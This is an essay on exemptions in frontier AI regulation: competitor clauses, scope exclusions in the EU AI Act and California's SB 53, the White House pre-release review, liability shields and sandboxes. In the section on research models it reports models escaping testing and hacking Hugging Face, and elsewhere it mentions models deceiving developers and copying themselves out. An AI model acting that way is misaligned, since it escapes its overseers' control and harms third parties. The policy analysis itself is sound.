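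Parfit (1984) discusses a case with the same structure in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

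Some courts reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could object that the worker would have developed the cancer anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favorable to the companies. Someone has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. A bystander can save a different person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, and that the poisoner alone is responsible for the death, because the bystander would not have acted this way without the poisoning. Likewise, if Halden would have stayed careful had Orrin been careful, perhaps only Orrin is to blame.

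That is at best a partial defence of the competitor clauses. The bystander saves a life and makes nobody worse off, and Halden would have to show something comparable. The bystander also responds to a poisoning that has already happened, whereas Anthropic's earlier exception covered even competitors that had not yet passed a threshold. Only excuses based on predictions can be circular, with each developer justifying its own risk by the risk it expects others to take.

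Parfit later changed his mind about the shooters. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he argued that nobody needs to appeal to what a group does together, and that each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe. On this view, a developer should keep a safeguard that has no downside if there is even a slight chance that the other developer will keep its own, but if there is a downside, the size of that chance matters.

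Suppose Halden's and Orrin's safeguards would save 100 lives together but none alone, and that Halden could save five lives by spending the money for its safeguards on something else. Halden should keep its safeguards if it sees more than a 5% chance that Orrin will have safeguards too. Dropping them is much harder to justify under this test than under a test of whether Orrin has safeguards today.

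Halden's choice can also change that chance. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover made a related point about a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. Glover accepts that this could be a good excuse if nothing else depended on the choice, but usually something does. A scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues and can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person who gives up makes others more likely to give up, as when people abandon a currency.

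He concedes that an obscure scientist with a family to feed might have too little influence for any of this to matter. But frontier developers do have influence, because there are only a handful of them, they watch each other closely, and governments listen to them. The worry about hypocrisy also applies, because if Anthropic had used its earlier exception, it would have been lobbying for rules it had just stopped following.

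### How small increases add up

Glover also tells a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody. The villagers are just as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small.

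A company that ignores increases in risk unless they are "meaningful" could make the bandits' mistake. Suppose each new model raises the total risk by 1% of its current level, and every developer considers that negligible. If ten companies each release four models in a year, the total risk will rise by about 49%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep". A developer could also make each increase look smaller by releasing models more often. Limiting the risk a company may add per year, rather than per model, would remove that loophole.

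Parfit illustrates the same mistake with nuclear reactors. An engineer might think it reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail catastrophically on a given day. But with enough reactors and components, engineers will soon have taken that chance a million times.

The combined harm from many models may also exceed the sum of their individual risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes how AI could gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. Evaluations of one model at a time could easily miss this gradual weakening.

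Philosophers disagree more about why small contributions to a large harm are wrong than about whether they are. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion that people should not ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers of others, but finds his three main arguments for it highly questionable. The companies' critics therefore still have some work to do in explaining why small contributions are wrong, but it would be strange to conclude from this that they are acceptable.

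OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor it cites prevents some of this erosion. Suppose Halden's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and Orrin's block 20%. Under a promise like OpenAI's, Halden could drop to 21%, but Orrin could not then cite Halden to justify weakening its own safeguards, because Halden's would still be more protective. If both companies made the promise and judged each other accurately, they could not take turns citing each other to justify weaker safeguards.

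Two companies that each promise to be more careful than the other could both weaken their safeguards if they misjudged each other. Suppose both block 90% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other blocks only 60%. Both could drop to 61% and still believe they were the more careful company. Making these estimates public would help, since the other company could object. The promise does little when the competitor has no safeguards, because almost any filter would then satisfy it.

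### When a safeguard is a waste

The case for exemptions is strongest when a safeguard is burdensome and prevents no harm. Parfit gives an example. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. Joining them would look noble, but the fifth person should obviously save the ten, who would otherwise die.

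Suppose Halden spends $50 million a year on filters against biological misuse, but anyone can download an equally capable model without them. The filters might prevent almost no misuse while blocking legitimate biologists. The money seems better spent on detecting outbreaks or screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help protect people against misuse of every model, including Orrin's.

This also answers a comparison critics often make between AI developers and airlines. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. But an airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever other airlines do, while filters against biological weapons protect the public, who remain exposed to every other model. The comparison therefore works well for bad medical advice, which harms a model's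 own users, but poorly for weapons.

Halden's case still differs from the fifth rescuer's, because the miners will be saved without the fifth rescuer's help, whereas the public will remain in danger if Halden gives up. Parfit argued in the same chapter that someone who could persuade a group to achieve a better result together ought to do so, even if they are already doing the best they can alone. Halden should therefore at least try to get Orrin to add filters before dropping its own.

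The defence also depends on how Halden spends the $50 million. If it trains a more capable model, it saves nobody and may increase the risk. None of OpenAI's conditions for lowering a safeguard requires the company to spend the savings on reducing risk in some other way.

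## Models, uses and purposes that the law leaves out

A company that invokes a competitor clause has to claim, at least to itself, that its model adds little risk. A company that relies on a scope exclusion does not have to make that claim, because lawmakers have already decided that the rule does not cover the model or the use. The EU's AI Act has several exclusions that matter to frontier developers. The digital omnibus, the proposal behind the Act's 2026 amendments, was mainly meant to postpone duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It left the provisions described here unchanged.

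### Defence and national security in the EU

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

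The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion a good deal. If Halden sells one system to both an army and a bank, the Act covers it. If the army lends its system to the police, the Act covers the police's use. The exclusion therefore helps developers that build a separate product for defence customers. Mistral, a French developer with an agreement to supply France's armed forces ministry, is an obvious candidate, but American developers could use the exclusion too.

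A defence system can still be stolen, or malfunction and harm civilians. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories to the EU's code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. The Act requires no such report for a purely military system, and each member state decides whether to tell anyone outside its defence ministry about the accident.

### Research and unreleased models

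Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It mostly helps universities, because a model that is also a commercial product does not qualify. Article 2(8) is far more useful to frontier developers because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, even if the aim is commercial. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The reasons given in the recitals are the freedom of science and the wish not to hold back innovation.

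Some companies keep a model in-house for months and use it heavily there. According to the recitals, a developer that uses its model purely for internal processes has not put it on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company whose model writes the code for the next model could plausibly claim this exclusion.

A model can be dangerous well before it is released as a product. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing when they escaped. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models between 9 and 13 July.

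Two other rules narrow the gap. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can happen during training. Signatories of the code must also protect their models against outside thieves and insiders, which under the code include a model that copies itself out of the company. Meta did not sign the code and has made no such commitment.

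### Open models and older models

Article 53(2) exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and allow anyone to use, modify and share them. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The reasoning is that an open model is already fairly transparent and helps research.

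This relief does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Frontier developers therefore benefit only through their smaller open models. Some of these might still be dangerous, since a developer can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small one on the large one's outputs. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but must identify it first.

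Article 111 gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Every large developer of that period benefits. The extension allows for the time it takes to document training that finished before the duties began. Most of these models are now well behind the frontier, but they include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights will remain in circulation regardless of what Meta documents in 2027.

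### Internal use in California

California's SB 53 has no exclusion for unreleased models and applies as soon as a developer begins a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A large developer's published framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Kodama and Chen add that the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and shares with the office.

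California still requires less of developers for internal use than for release. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The quarterly summaries go to the state, not the public. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer must report the incident only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face break-in quite possibly required no report.

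The revenue threshold creates an odder gap. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that year that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could train an enormous model, use it only internally and earn nothing. California would never require it to produce a framework or a quarterly summary, though it would still have to report incidents.

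### The White House review and open-weight models

The American federal government reviews some models before release under a voluntary scheme. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up the scheme. It covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, designates as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but Trump rejected it in May.

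The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. That distinction comes from the framework, which officials finished by 1 August and discussed with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The framework also expressly avoids restricting open models after their release. During a review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs, so a developer of open-weight models avoids some inconvenience as well as a delay.

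Excluding open-weight models from the tests benefits Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose open Kimi K3 rivals the best American systems. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials had told American companies that the tests would not apply to their Chinese rivals' open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

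In June, before the voluntary framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved customers, and OpenAI agreed. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman described the government as approving access "customer by customer". A developer that saw this happen has good reason to want to be excluded from the framework, even though it is voluntary.

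Officials have mostly defended the exclusion by praising open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that open models have a tremendous role to play, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them would hand leadership in the field to other countries. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers would submit their models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the consultant Joseph Hoefer calls the framework a tool for cooperation before release that was never going to suit Moonshot or Alibaba.

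The exclusion may not last. On 12 August, Wired reported that the White House planned to include open models once they matched the best closed ones. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, put the change a few months away. The White House does not appear to have announced it by early December. Meta and Nvidia have signed the September accord, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its audits and board oversight without mentioning any exception for open models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The accord provides some of the same scrutiny for American companies, but Moonshot has signed no such agreement.

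Outsiders know about the exclusion only because people at the briefings talked to reporters. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House has published neither. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said the government does not have to share a document with everyone just because it is unclassified.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government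 argued, among other things, that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing it might show attackers which weaknesses the government can detect. The argument is much less convincing for the definition of a covered model. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could safely publish the definitions and criteria, and warns that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism. The government's testing centre is of little help to outsiders because it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

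### One model in three settings

Suppose Halden, a large Californian developer, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. For six months, only its engineers use the model. Halden then supplies it to a European defence ministry, and a year later publishes the weights for anyone to download.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Mostly excluded, but Halden must notify the Commission if it plans a European release | Published framework, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports and whistleblower protections |
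| Supply to the ministry | Military system excluded; duties on the underlying model open to argument | The same duties, plus a transparency report |
| Open weights | Full duties for a model with systemic risk | The same duties, except that Halden no longer has to secure these weights |

The middle row is the least certain under EU law. Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, which are finished products, while Article 2(8) mentions both systems and models. So a literal reader could conclude that Halden still owes the duties that apply to the model inside the ministry's system. Halden would answer that the EU cannot supervise a ministry's weapons software by inspecting its main component, and the treaties give that argument reasonable support.

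Under California's SB 53, the ministry counts as a third party, so Halden must publish its transparency report when it first supplies the model. It may leave out details to protect trade secrets, public safety or American national security. The result would be different if the customer were the Pentagon, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

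When Halden publishes the weights, the Act applies in full. Halden must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The open licence doesn't exempt Halden from these duties because the model is above 10²⁵ operations. If Halden has signed the code, it should normally give independent evaluators access before the release, for a recommended minimum of twenty working days. It can skip this step if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. California may require no new transparency report if the model has not changed since the ministry received it. The White House framework, as companies heard it in August, would not cover the open release.

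### Legal categories and danger

Halden's model is equally good at hacking in all three settings, yet the European duties that apply to it range from almost none to the full set. Critics of scope exclusions object that the boundaries follow legal categories rather than danger. Defenders can reply that danger depends on access as well as ability, since forty engineers in a guarded building are less likely to misuse a model than a million strangers. This reply works well for misuse but poorly for loss of control, because a model can also escape from a guarded building.

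The strongest reason for the EU to exempt military systems from the Act is that its member states never gave it power over national security. It cannot acquire that power just because the exemption leaves a dangerous gap. But this reason applies only to the EU. France or Germany could impose equivalent rules on its own defence ministry, although the Act does not require either to do so.

State secrecy does not justify excluding military models from safety rules entirely. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out what the government can detect, but objects that the executive order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Inspectors with security clearances could check a military model without publishing anything.

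Freedom of research is a good reason to exempt a university's experiments, but a much weaker reason to exempt an unreleased model that thousands of employees rely on every day. Under California's law, Halden has to report on the risks of such a model but does not have to wait for approval before experimenting.

Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open-weight and closed models have different lifecycles, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. The lifecycles differ only after release. Before then, an open-weight model is on its developer's servers like any other, and the government could test it just as easily. Nobody can recall the model after release, which makes the earlier test more valuable. A better argument for excluding open-weight models is that only American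 developers would bear the delay if Chinese ones refused to take part. Still, a thirty-day delay seems worth accepting to test a highly capable model before an irreversible release.

Article 53(2) of the AI Act is an example of how to limit an exclusion by capability: it relaxes some rules for open-source models, but not for those powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The exclusions in Articles 2(3) and 2(8) have no such limit, so they apply equally to models of any capability.

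## Being treated as compliant, or shielded from liability, in return for cooperation

Some exemptions are part of an exchange, unlike scope exclusions, which require nothing in return. The developer accepts testing, publishes information or signs a voluntary code, and the state waives another rule or a penalty, or takes away somebody's right to sue.

Under substitute compliance, a regulator treats a company as compliant with one rule because the company has accepted another. Suppose Halden, an AI developer, must pass a thirty-day safety test at home and a nearly identical one abroad. If the home regulator accepts the foreign result, Halden saves a month and nobody is less safe. The exchange weakens safety if the foreign test covers a different danger, or if Halden only has to register for the test.

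### OpenAI's letter to California

OpenAI proposed substitute compliance in a letter to Governor Newsom in August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), written by the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

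In the letter, Lehane mainly argued that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also warned that inconsistent rules would burden American developers while Chinese developers ignored them. His best argument was that some tests need classified information, which federal agencies have and California does not, so the state might do more for safety by encouraging developers to work with those agencies.

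But OpenAI offered California nothing new. A week earlier it had announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models. Either commitment would have been enough under the proposal, so the proposal could only have changed the behaviour of a developer that had made neither.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds objects that OpenAI described its request as harmonisation when it was asking for substitution. Authorities with harmonised rules share definitions and paperwork, but each can still enforce its own rules. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have relied on a voluntary code and individually negotiated testing agreements, and it could not have enforced either.

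The letter also made signing the code the condition, so a developer could have signed it, ignored it and still counted as compliant in California. The European Commission was not due to start enforcing the code until seven months after SB 53 took effect, so until then such a developer would have faced little risk of enforcement from either California or the Commission.

The rules address overlapping but not identical harms. The code is stricter than SB 53 in places. For example, its signatories must report a death within ten days, while California normally allows fifteen. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A federal testing agreement like OpenAI's is much narrower, since it covers model capabilities that bear on national security, not how the company manages risk.

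### What SB 53 allows instead

California adopted a small part of the idea. The final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's own rules on reporting serious incidents. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that wants to follow it instead must declare that to the office.

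The developer then counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet it is a violation of California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard is no longer equivalent.

These terms address the problem of developers signing up without complying. Federal guidance is often unenforceable, but under these terms California could penalise a developer that chose to follow a guidance document and then didn't. However, the federal standard need not require any report to California, so state officials might never hear of an incident that a federal agency knows about.

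The arrangement covers only incident reports. A large developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports, and the EU code cannot serve as a substitute because it is not federal. Governor Newsom left open the possibility of a broader arrangement later. In a note on the signing, reported by CIO Dive, he said California would act to align its rules with national standards that maintained or exceeded its protections.

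### Shields against lawsuits

A safe harbour protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or penalties. The public loses compensation, and the developer has less incentive to be careful in ways that no rule mentions.

Suppose Halden could spend $30 million on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $100 million in expected damage. If Halden had to pay for accidents, it would have a strong commercial reason to take the precaution, but with a complete shield it would save $30 million by doing nothing. Liability is an imperfect incentive even without a shield, because a company cannot pay more than it has and a court may take years to work out who caused what. A clear safe harbour could also persuade a careful developer to release something useful that it would otherwise hold back. Still, a shield removes a good deal of incentive,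 which its conditions have to replace.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms from any model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

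California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists both the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, among the bill's opponents in January 2026. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill as it then stood "lacks clear incentives". The bill's sponsor, Fathom, argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a regulator, and compared them with the private bodies that set standards for financial reporting.

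Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026, without the immunity or the presumption. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The state has until 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors, who may take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. A developer that volunteers gets some evidence to show a court, which is a fair reward for an audit but may not persuade many developers to get one.

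The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, concerns everyday errors rather than catastrophes. It would make developers immune from civil lawsuits, including claims under state law, over errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client.

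In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures.

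If Halden's model got a dose wrong and a doctor failed to notice, the patient could still sue the doctor, but could sue Halden only if it had been reckless or worse. This is partly justified because the disclosures go to the person best placed to catch the error, so they help prevent the harm for which Halden escapes liability. But a doctor cannot find every flaw by reading documentation, and Halden would pay nothing for ordinary carelessness. Halden would have thirty days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

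Illinois SB 3444 went much further. In exchange for a safety protocol and a transparency report, it would shield developers from liability for incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such an incident could involve a biological weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

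The protocol could be a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but the bill did not withdraw the liability shield if the developer stopped following the protocol afterwards. Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify in the two ways OpenAI had proposed to California.

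OpenAI backed the bill, and a spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, their liability typically does not depend on whether they were at fault. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

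That criticism seems right. A published protocol might make a catastrophe slightly less likely, but victims would lose any claim for ordinary negligence, and the developer would have much less financial reason to go beyond the protocol. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois instead enacted a law requiring outside audits. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, even though the separate liability shield had stalled. At least in this case, the state won the companies' support for audits without giving up its residents' right to sue.

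### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while the government watches the results. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would create one for AI. A company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation for it.

An applicant for a waiver would have to show how the benefits of its product outweigh the risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The waiver would not protect it from civil lawsuits. Legisletter's *S. 2750* explains that each waiver would last two years and that the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The company would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed people's health, caused economic damage or involved unfair or deceptive trade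 practices.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the senator says that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" because each company would sign an agreement making it responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points to two weaknesses in how the government would grant waivers. A company would get its waiver automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days, so an overworked agency could approve an application that no one had read. The White House office could also overrule an agency that refused a waiver.

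The bill had not become law by February 2026, when AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) last collected its text. For now, it would do little to exempt frontier developers from rules about catastrophic risk, because no general federal statute covers the subject. If Congress passed one and left agencies to write the detailed regulations, a developer might be able to apply for a waiver from those regulations too.

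### Preemption in return for federal rules

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would be the largest such exchange. Developers would accept one set of federal rules, and states would lose the power to impose their own. Whether the public gains depends almost entirely on the federal rules.

According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the White House's March 2026 recommendations called for preempting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in return.

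Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft provided for evaluators, who would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

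Three proposals in Congress would regulate developers without displacing stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would be a poor replacement for state law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, rather than shielding them from liability.

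ARI had argued for narrow preemption in its conditions for a federal law. Under its plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, following a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Compliance would not give developers immunity from lawsuits, and states could set stricter rules. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

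ARI's plan differs from ordinary preemption when a developer breaks the rules. Suppose a federal law and a state law both require Halden to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and Halden reports nothing. If the federal law has displaced the state law, only the federal government can act, and it may choose not to. Under ARI's plan, Halden has not complied with the federal rule, so it has not satisfied the state requirement either.

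State laws have so far differed less than developers might suggest by objecting that fifty states could each still add to the federal minimum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Illinois has also used preemption itself, barring its cities and counties from regulating AI. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national standard that merely copied California's would be too weak, and calls for federal agencies to have the power to set safety standards and enforce them.

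### Separate documents for the law

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework, and in return California can fine the developer for not following it. A developer that promises more therefore gives the state more grounds to penalise it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to serve as this framework.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, calls Anthropic's framework "significantly thinner" than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The document that California can enforce is vague, and the detailed commitments are in the voluntary policy.

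The separation soon mattered, because the implied promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy, not its legally binding framework. Anthropic might have dropped the promise even if it had been in the framework, since SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to the framework but does not prevent them. However, California could have fined Anthropic for breaking the promise while it was part of the framework.

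The charge also partly applies to OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers of hacking ability but requires only "appropriate" safeguards for each, without saying what they are. OpenAI's binding promises are vaguer than its voluntary ones, but they are harder to escape because they have no competitor clause.

A respectable reason to keep two documents is that if a state could fine a company for missing any goal it published, the company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. SB 53 also reaches voluntary policies in part, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said that it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it was not, California could plausibly bring a case, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the state could do nothing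 if Anthropic openly weakened the policy.

### A test for a fair exchange

At their best, these exchanges save effort without lowering protection. Few people can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, and it makes little sense for them to repeat the same test for several governments. An exchange can also give a developer a reason to cooperate before any law requires it, when officials still have much to learn about the technology.

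A fair exchange should meet three conditions. The rule the developer accepts must protect against the same harm at least as well as the rule it escapes. The developer must prove that it is doing what it agreed to do, and it must lose the benefit if it stops.

| Exchange | Same harm, equal protection? | What the developer must show | When it loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 proposal | Only in part | A signature or an agreement | Not specified |
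| SB 53 on incident reports | Yes, or nearly | That it meets the federal standard | When it falls short, or equivalence ends |
| RISE Act | Only in part | Public documents about the model | When a missing update causes harm |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No | A protocol followed until release, and a report | Not for breaches after release |
| SANDBOX Act | Depends on the rule waived | That benefits outweigh risks | After two years, unless renewed |
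| ARI's preemption plan | Yes | Compliance, checked by the government | When it breaks the federal rule |

The last condition is especially hard to meet when the immunity covers catastrophes. Outsiders may discover that a developer broke its promises only after people have died. Removing the immunity then helps the victims but comes too late to prevent the harm, so somebody has to check the developer's conduct while the immunity is in force.

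Cooperation that was equivalent to following the law can also stop being equivalent after both sides have agreed to the exchange. OpenAI's letter relied on CAISI's ability to carry out sophisticated reviews, but CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. If California had accepted the proposal in 2025, an agreement with CAISI might still count as full compliance with state law. The clause in SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring the state to withdraw its approval of a federal standard that is no longer equivalent.

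## How bargaining between developers and governments produces exemptions

Governments seldom pay frontier developers to accept tests, share information or support a bill, but they can offer an exemption instead. An exemption does not appear in any budget, and a developer may value releasing a model a month early more than any subsidy a legislature would approve. Whether the two sides agree on an exemption, and how generous it is, depends largely on what each would get without a deal.

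### How the two sides divide the gains

Suppose a government wants Halden's help testing models for hacking ability, and Halden wants a shorter wait before release. A deal would be worth 10 units of benefit in total, and a broader exemption would give Halden a larger share. The disagreement point is what each side gets while they have no deal.

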